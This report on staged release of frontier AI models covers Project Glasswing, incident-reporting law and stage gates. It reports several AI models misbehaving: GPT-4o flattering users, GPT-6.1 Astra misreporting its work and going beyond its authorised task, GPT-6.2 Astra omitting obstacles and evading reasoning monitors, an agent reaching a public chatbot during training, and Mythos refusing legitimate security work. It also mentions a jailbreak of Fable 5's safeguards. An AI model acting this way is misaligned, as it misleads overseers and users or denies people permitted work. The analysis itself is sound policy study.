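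On 18 May, Anthropic said publicly that partners could generally disclose that they were taking part and share findings, practices, tools and code with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the change as a response to his letter. That is doubtful, since Computing dates the letter to the same day and Babu reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about it the week before. Pressure from regulators and politicians in general may still have played a part.

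The new terms allowed partners to share findings but did not require them to. A company that does not want to admit to a flaw can still fix it quietly, and a smaller organisation using the same code may never hear of it. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* mentions one way around this, Anthropic's plan to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, on flaws the model had found in the financial system.

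### What Glasswing found in software

Anthropic published its first report on 22 May, about halfway through the promised 90 days. The company said the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 faults, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

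The report also described a separate project in which Anthropic itself used the model to search open-source software for flaws. The table tracks that search over time. The May figures come from the report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message in which the software engineer Alan Coopersmith copied the company's new public tally (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from a later version of the tally (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws that Anthropic's other models found.

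| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The biggest drop in the number of findings comes before maintainers hear about them. Outside security firms reproduce each flaw and write a report. By November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws, and they judged 94% of those real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. Mozilla had asked for this before Project Glasswing began. While Anthropic staff were confirming and reporting their first Firefox flaw, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged the staff to send everything in bulk.

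Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write the repairs. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, the company said there were few patches partly because it had reported the flaws only recently, and it expected many more to follow. That explanation was much weaker by November, when about 60% of the reports made by 22 May would still have lacked a patch even if every known patch had been for one of them. The real share is uncertain because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

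Outsiders can partly check these claims. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details, and reveals the details later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the details haven't changed since it was published. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the method. A matching hash doesn't show whether a flaw is real or serious, and the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records.

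Five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the published records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found 202 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who received five reports from the model. One was a real security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were mistakes.

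VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected more broadly that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

His complaint applies most strongly to the partners' 10,000 flaws. Anthropic's public tally covers only open-source software, so outsiders cannot use it to learn how many of those 10,000 are real or how many the partners have fixed.

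### What partners learned about the model

A developer looking for hazards that show only in use wants to know how its own model behaved, as well as what flaws were found in software such as Firefox. The Glasswing partners published much less about the model's behavior than about software flaws.

Cloudflare is an exception. It ran the model on more than 50 of its code repositories and described the results in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). The version for partners lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, yet it sometimes refused legitimate security work, and did so inconsistently. It declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case it confirmed several serious flaws but refused to write a demonstration attack, then gave a different answer when staff rephrased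 the request.

Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were too unreliable to serve as a safety barrier, and that any such model needs further safeguards before general release. Its staff also let the model write repairs, and a few of these fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else. A pre-release test that checks only whether the flaw is gone would miss this.

This is useful evidence about the model, but it is one company's account and doesn't include the number of refusals or failed repairs. Anthropic's May report gives the number of flaws at every stage of repair, but not the number of the model's own failures. A developer could publish a count of these failures by listing each kind of misbehaviour, how many users reported it and whether the developer had reproduced it.

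Rival developers need some of this information too, because models trained in similar ways often fail in similar ways. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and any remedies they have found. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in 2025. Developers are more likely to share a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards than a fault that embarrasses only the company that found it. They also have less reason to share with smaller competitors, who may then have to discover the same fault through their own customers.

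### When to delay publication

If a software flaw becomes public before it is repaired, attackers learn what to target. By long-standing convention, people who find a flaw tell the maker privately and publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair is released. The wait after a repair gives users time to install it before the flaw becomes public. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to hurry.

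Nobody has found a deadline that suits every case. In 2015, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software when its 90-day deadline expired, before Microsoft had released a fix, and Microsoft accused it of playing "gotcha". By contrast, according to VulnCheck, by June 2026 Anthropic had still not disclosed ten flaws it had reported, even though they had passed the 90-day limit.

Anthropic has shortened its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, and Anthropic publishes sooner if a repair appears. Makers that are close to a repair can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a repair, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

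The shorter deadlines make sense if other models will soon find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others were finding some of them independently. But a deadline doesn't add volunteers, so if a maintainer already has more reports than she can handle, a 30-day limit may only let attackers read about the flaws sooner. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to prevent this by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

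Most findings about a model's behaviour should be published sooner than software flaws. If an assistant sometimes overwrites spreadsheets, publishing that fact helps attackers very little and lets users make copies. The developer can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once, without waiting months for customers to install an update. But a jailbreak or a reliable way of hijacking an agent should be handled like a software flaw. The developer can warn users immediately about the kind of task to avoid, and publish the method after the repair.

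### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now give developers deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The voluntary European code of practice explains how a developer can meet the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious security breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
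| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Similar critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

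The European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and signatories must follow up at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. California must also give the public a way to report incidents, so a first user there could tell the state directly. Its whistleblower protection covers certain employees of the developer but not a customer's staff.

Most of what a limited trial reveals falls below these thresholds. A browser assistant that deletes a user's emails would rarely count, and neither would a model that refuses work inconsistently. The rules also bind developers, while first users are often the only ones who know what happened. The EU AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but the omnibus postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a developer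 that wants to hear from its first users has to require them by contract to report.

Reports to the authorities don't necessarily reach other users, either. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be frank, but a hospital about to install the same system learns nothing from a confidential report on another hospital.

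### What companies told investors about 1,901 incidents

Companies listed in the United States have an older duty to warn investors about important risks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked how much these warnings tell the public about harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after. The researchers used language models to sort incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked the models' work against human coders.

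In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk by its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

In filings to investors, companies that had built the system involved in an incident had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's system. Most first users are using someone else's system, so these filings are a poor place to look for their findings.

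The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had left out fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But counting by type overstates how well companies covered these incidents, since a vague sentence about inaccurate AI counts as covering a particular accident. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases depend largely on news reports, so they contain few of the small failures that a trial would reveal.

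The law doesn't require companies to tell investors about every incident, and Allmendinger and colleagues don't accuse companies of breaking it. A fault that injures a bystander may cost a large company too little for investors to care. The researchers therefore want regulators to make such harm expensive for the company, or to require companies to disclose harm to others as well as to themselves.

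### Terms for an agreement with first users

A developer and a first user can settle most of these problems in writing before the trial starts. The agreement should cover the following points:

- **What to report.** Give examples of failures, including near misses and odd behaviour that did no damage. Ask for harm to anyone outside the trial within 24 hours, so that the developer can meet its own legal deadlines, and for everything else at a weekly interview.
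- **Who receives it.** Name one contact at the developer, and require a written answer. Serious reports also go to whoever decides on widening access.
- **Records.** State what the developer keeps, for how long and who may read it. If it keeps nothing, the user stores its own logs during the trial and searches them when the developer asks.
- **Training.** Treat permission to train on the user's data separately from monitoring, and don't make access depend on it.
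- **Protection.** The developer won't end access because a user reported a fault or its own honest mistake. Deliberate misuse is a different matter.
- **Payment.** Cover the staff time that reporting takes, and pay it even if the user finds nothing.
- **Freedom to warn.** Either side may tell regulators, affected bystanders and other organisations at risk. A confidentiality clause can protect the user's name and business secrets, but never the existence of a danger.
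- **Publication.** Software flaws and jailbreaks follow a fixed deadline, with a short extension if a repair is close. The developer tells the other first users about ordinary misbehaviour as soon as it has confirmed it, and publishes a summary when the trial ends.
- **Later programmes.** These terms survive if the user moves to another scheme, as Glasswing's members did in October 2026 when Anthropic transferred them to its Cyber Verification Program.

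## Widening, pausing or withdrawing access

Once the first users report their findings, the developer can give more people access, leave access unchanged while it investigates, or withdraw the system. By then customers are waiting, and the sales staff may have promised a date. The developer should therefore write down the conditions for each choice before the trial starts, when nobody knows which one the results will support.

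### Writing a stage gate

A stage gate sets a minimum amount of use, limits on incidents and a test for repairs. It also names the person who decides and gives that person the means to withdraw the system.

The earlier example of an office assistant shows how to set the numbers. Its developer planned an eight-week trial of about 4.8 million uses to rule out a fault that misdirects a confidential file once in 100,000 uses, and expected to learn of half of the cases.

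If the developer required that no file go astray, it would have to reject nearly every acceptable system or break its own rule. Even an assistant ten times safer than the developer needs would lead to two or three reports on average in a trial of that length, with only a 9% chance of none. The developer can instead calculate how many reports would still rule out the failure rate it fears. With 4.8 million uses, up to 15 reports would do so at 95% confidence if the failures are independent. But ten reports from one office would suggest that the assistant has a fault that shows up in that kind of workplace, which the average would hide.

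Such an allowance makes sense only for harm that people can reverse, so the gate should also sort incidents by severity.

| Kind of incident | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The assistant refuses a reasonable request | Record it and carry on |
| Serious but reversible | A confidential file reaches the wrong colleague, who deletes it | Widen access if there are no more than 15 reports, otherwise hold |
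| Severe | The assistant makes a payment that nobody can recover, or tries to get round a restriction | Withdraw the permission or the whole system the same day |

A repair needs its own test. If a fault came back in one in five replays before the repair, the developer needs 14 clean replays to be 95% confident that the repair made a difference. If it came back in only one in 20, the developer needs 59.

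Repeating the whole trial after each failure can also mislead. Suppose a system fails so often that it has a 5% chance of passing a trial. If the developer runs five trials and the repairs between them fix nothing, the system has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

The person who decides whether to widen, pause or withdraw access should not have a bonus that depends on the launch, and someone with the same powers should be on call at all hours. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on Sunday 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. The company's monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

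If the evidence is incomplete when the decision is due, access should stay as it is. A developer can also pause only part of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities involving its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported.

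OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and promised paying ChatGPT customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short can reveal an obvious fault, but it is too short to meet a condition that takes eight weeks to test.

### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can widen access by adding users or by letting the system do more, such as sending emails on its own. Each kind of widening exposes different faults, and some are easier to reverse than others.

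| Change | Faults it may expose | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Rare failures, and mistakes by less careful people | Their accounts |
| More tools and permissions | Actions with lasting effects | The permission, but not a payment already made |
| Weaker restrictions | Misuse, and failures in work that filters used to block | Future answers, but not those that users have saved |
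| More countries | Failures with other languages, software and laws | Access from a particular place |

Suppose 1,000 users report four wrongly addressed emails a week. The developer admits 9,000 more users and, on the same day, lets the assistant send emails without approval. Reports rise to 100 a week. At the original rate, 10,000 users would report 40, but the other 60 could come from the new permission or from less careful newcomers. If the developer had first given the permission to the original 1,000 users and seen reports rise from four to ten, it would have known the permission was the cause.

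Making one change at a time is slow. Four changes at eight weeks each would take 32 weeks, and Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A developer in a hurry can test two changes at once with four groups of users, where two groups get one change each, a third gets both and a fourth gets neither. This also shows whether the two changes together cause trouble that neither causes alone, which making changes one at a time would reveal only at the last step.

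### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, along with safety tests that focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings.

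The automated results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users.

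The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the signals it used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on the test. OpenAI also suspects that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it still had the old version and controlled the servers, but it had rolled the model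 out too fast to learn from one group of users before moving on to the next.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. He is right that the testers had noticed something those measures did not detect. But if any vague discomfort could block a launch indefinitely, few updates would be released. It would be more practical to hold the update until someone finds out what is bothering the testers. In this case, a few days of testing how the model responded to angry or impulsive users might have been enough.

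OpenAI said problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

For some updates, OpenAI planned an additional "alpha" stage for volunteers willing to give direct feedback. They can describe problems that a rating leaves out, such as the model talking them into something they regretted. But they may enjoy a model's flattery and not mention it unless the company asks.

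### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic widened access to Mythos-level abilities by releasing a more restricted product. On 9 June 2026, it launched two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these block clearly harmful requests and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

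An invented example shows how many harmless requests such a margin can block. Suppose 1,000 requests in every million are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5% would stop only 40 more harmful requests, but about 40,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic accepted that users would complain so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

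In the weeks before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

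This was good evidence of improvement. But a stage gate would also specify how effective the safeguards had to be, which a comparison with earlier models cannot establish. A week before the launch, Anthropic had said that general release would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. Outsiders had no published threshold for judging whether Fable 5 met that condition.

Anthropic could also learn little from Project Glasswing's security work about how the public would use Fable 5. The safeguards dealt with misuse that Anthropic knew about, but offered less protection against mistakes in ordinary work, where no classifier would flag the request as dangerous.

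Anthropic has since relaxed restrictions for chosen groups while keeping them for everyone else. The company says security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on ordinary models such as Opus 5.5 as well as on Mythos 5.2. It can then withdraw a capability from one group without taking the model away from the others.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to withdraw both models three days after launching them. On 12 June, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

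The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The directive cited national security, but according to Anthropic the letter gave no details. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

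Anthropic argued that the method was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, agreed with Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Stamos said almost nobody in the security industry thought the government's action had a factual basis. He works for an AI security company, so he is not entirely detached from the industry, but his reading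 fits Anthropic's results.

The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's demonstration added little to what attackers could already do. It does not rule out that the same trick could have unlocked something worse. The government therefore had reason to investigate, but much less reason to issue an order that shut out hundreds of millions of people before anyone had checked.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners:

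- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since the request was apparently simple. This may explain part of the dispute, because someone who judges a trick by how easy it is will be more alarmed than someone who judges it by what it produces. If a developer and a regulator agreed beforehand on how to combine the scores, they would have less to argue about in an emergency.

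The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The more powerful model came back first, which O'Brien notes is odd, but this order is consistent with staged release because officials can watch a few known defenders more easily than the general public.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also made the model refuse harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

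The directive did not remove every version of the technology. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. A developer that can switch access off by customer, country and capability can confine a withdrawal to the users or functions that caused the problem. If an order depends on nationality, the developer also needs to know its users' nationalities before the order arrives.

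Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release under a clear and transparent law. No such law settled its dispute with the government, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. No outside customer had the model yet. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, or continued beyond its authorised task without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

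Mint reports that the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Customers would have liked this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. Someone who judged the model only by how many tasks it finished might have approved it.

The decision is a good example of a hold, because first users would have had difficulty reporting the faults. A customer who relies on an agent's own account of its work may never learn that it left something out. Tests with a complete record of the agent's actions are better at finding such omissions than a pilot in which customers see only the final summary.

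OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to its system card, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

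That weakness resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the shelved model. If OpenAI had published the limit that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 met it or the company had lowered its standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes its similar scores less reassuring, so a stage gate for such a model should give more weight to records of real work.

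### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Choosing the first users carefully protects nobody if other people can also get in. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, members of a private Discord channel gained access to it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says they used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

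They also had to find the model. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* explains that they guessed its online location from the format of Anthropic's other models and from details leaked from Mercor, an AI recruitment company. They reportedly used the model regularly for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and a source said they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

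Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. The reported harm was slight only because these intruders were curious about new models and did not want to attack anyone. Project Glasswing's selection rules did not stop the intruders, because the login came from a company that evaluated models for Anthropic.

A developer's list of first users should include every contractor and evaluator who can access the system. The developer can tie each login to one person and one approved device, so that a borrowed password is useless on its own, and can compare each account's activity with the work it was opened for. Someone hired to evaluate a model might have good reason to build a website, but weeks of such work would justify a call to ask why.

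### Attackers, rivals and false reassurance

Criminals have little reason to reveal themselves during a trial, because they can wait until anyone can open an account. Vetted users will rarely try the same methods in the meantime. Once access is open, a developer may have little time to respond. The government received a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, despite thousands of hours of testing.

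A developer can partly address this by paying outsiders to attack the system, as Anthropic does through a bug-reporting programme for Fable 5. It can also treat the first weeks of general availability as another stage, with limits on use and extra staff to watch for misuse. If customers refuse to let Anthropic keep their data, it plans to run automated checks on records that stay in the customers' own systems.

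A trial without incidents can also persuade people that a system is safe when nobody has examined it closely. In the earlier two-period example, the developer initially put the chance that its system was harmful at 10%, and full release was worthwhile only if that chance was below about 6.7%. A clean trial with a detection probability of 0.5 would lower the chance to 5.3%, which is low enough for full release. With a detection probability of 0.25, the chance would fall only to 7.7%, and the developer should still withhold full release. The gate should therefore require an estimate of the detection probability, recorded before the trial, because people tend to rate a test more highly once they have passed it.

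Rivals may release equally capable systems while a developer is still restricting access to its own. RUSI notes that the gap on cyber tests between closed models and those with published weights has narrowed sharply. Once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, a restriction meant to give defenders a head start is less useful, and the developer should review it.

A rival's release doesn't make the developer's own system more reliable. An office agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files shouldn't be released just because a competitor has released one with the same fault. The gate should specify which restrictions a rival's launch can affect, so that executives don't use the launch as an excuse to drop all of them.

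### When withdrawal is costly or impossible

The longer a trial lasts, the harder it becomes to end. A company may stop training people to do the work by hand, or promise its own customers a service that depends on the system. If a serious hazard then appears, withdrawing access also causes harm, and the company may plead to keep it. Fable 5, for example, suddenly became unavailable for 19 days, even to customers who had done nothing wrong.

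A developer can require each first user to keep a way of doing the work without the system, and can test this by switching the system off for a day halfway through the trial. The test would also reveal dependence that users hadn't mentioned in interviews. If withdrawing the system completely would be dangerous, as in a hospital that uses it to schedule operations, the developer can first remove the permission that causes the harm or restore an older version.

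A developer cannot pause or withdraw access to a model once it has published the weights. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI twice delayed publishing the weights of a new model in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests. Altman explained that the company could not take the model back after its release, according to the Russian news site Rambler (*OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*).

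A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on its own servers to find faults that appear in ordinary work. It would still learn little about what people do after they remove the safeguards or retrain the model, because users of a hosted system cannot freely do either. The developer can have specialists try both before publication, but in the end it can only publish or keep waiting. It should require stronger evidence to publish than to widen access to a hosted model, because it cannot take the weights back.
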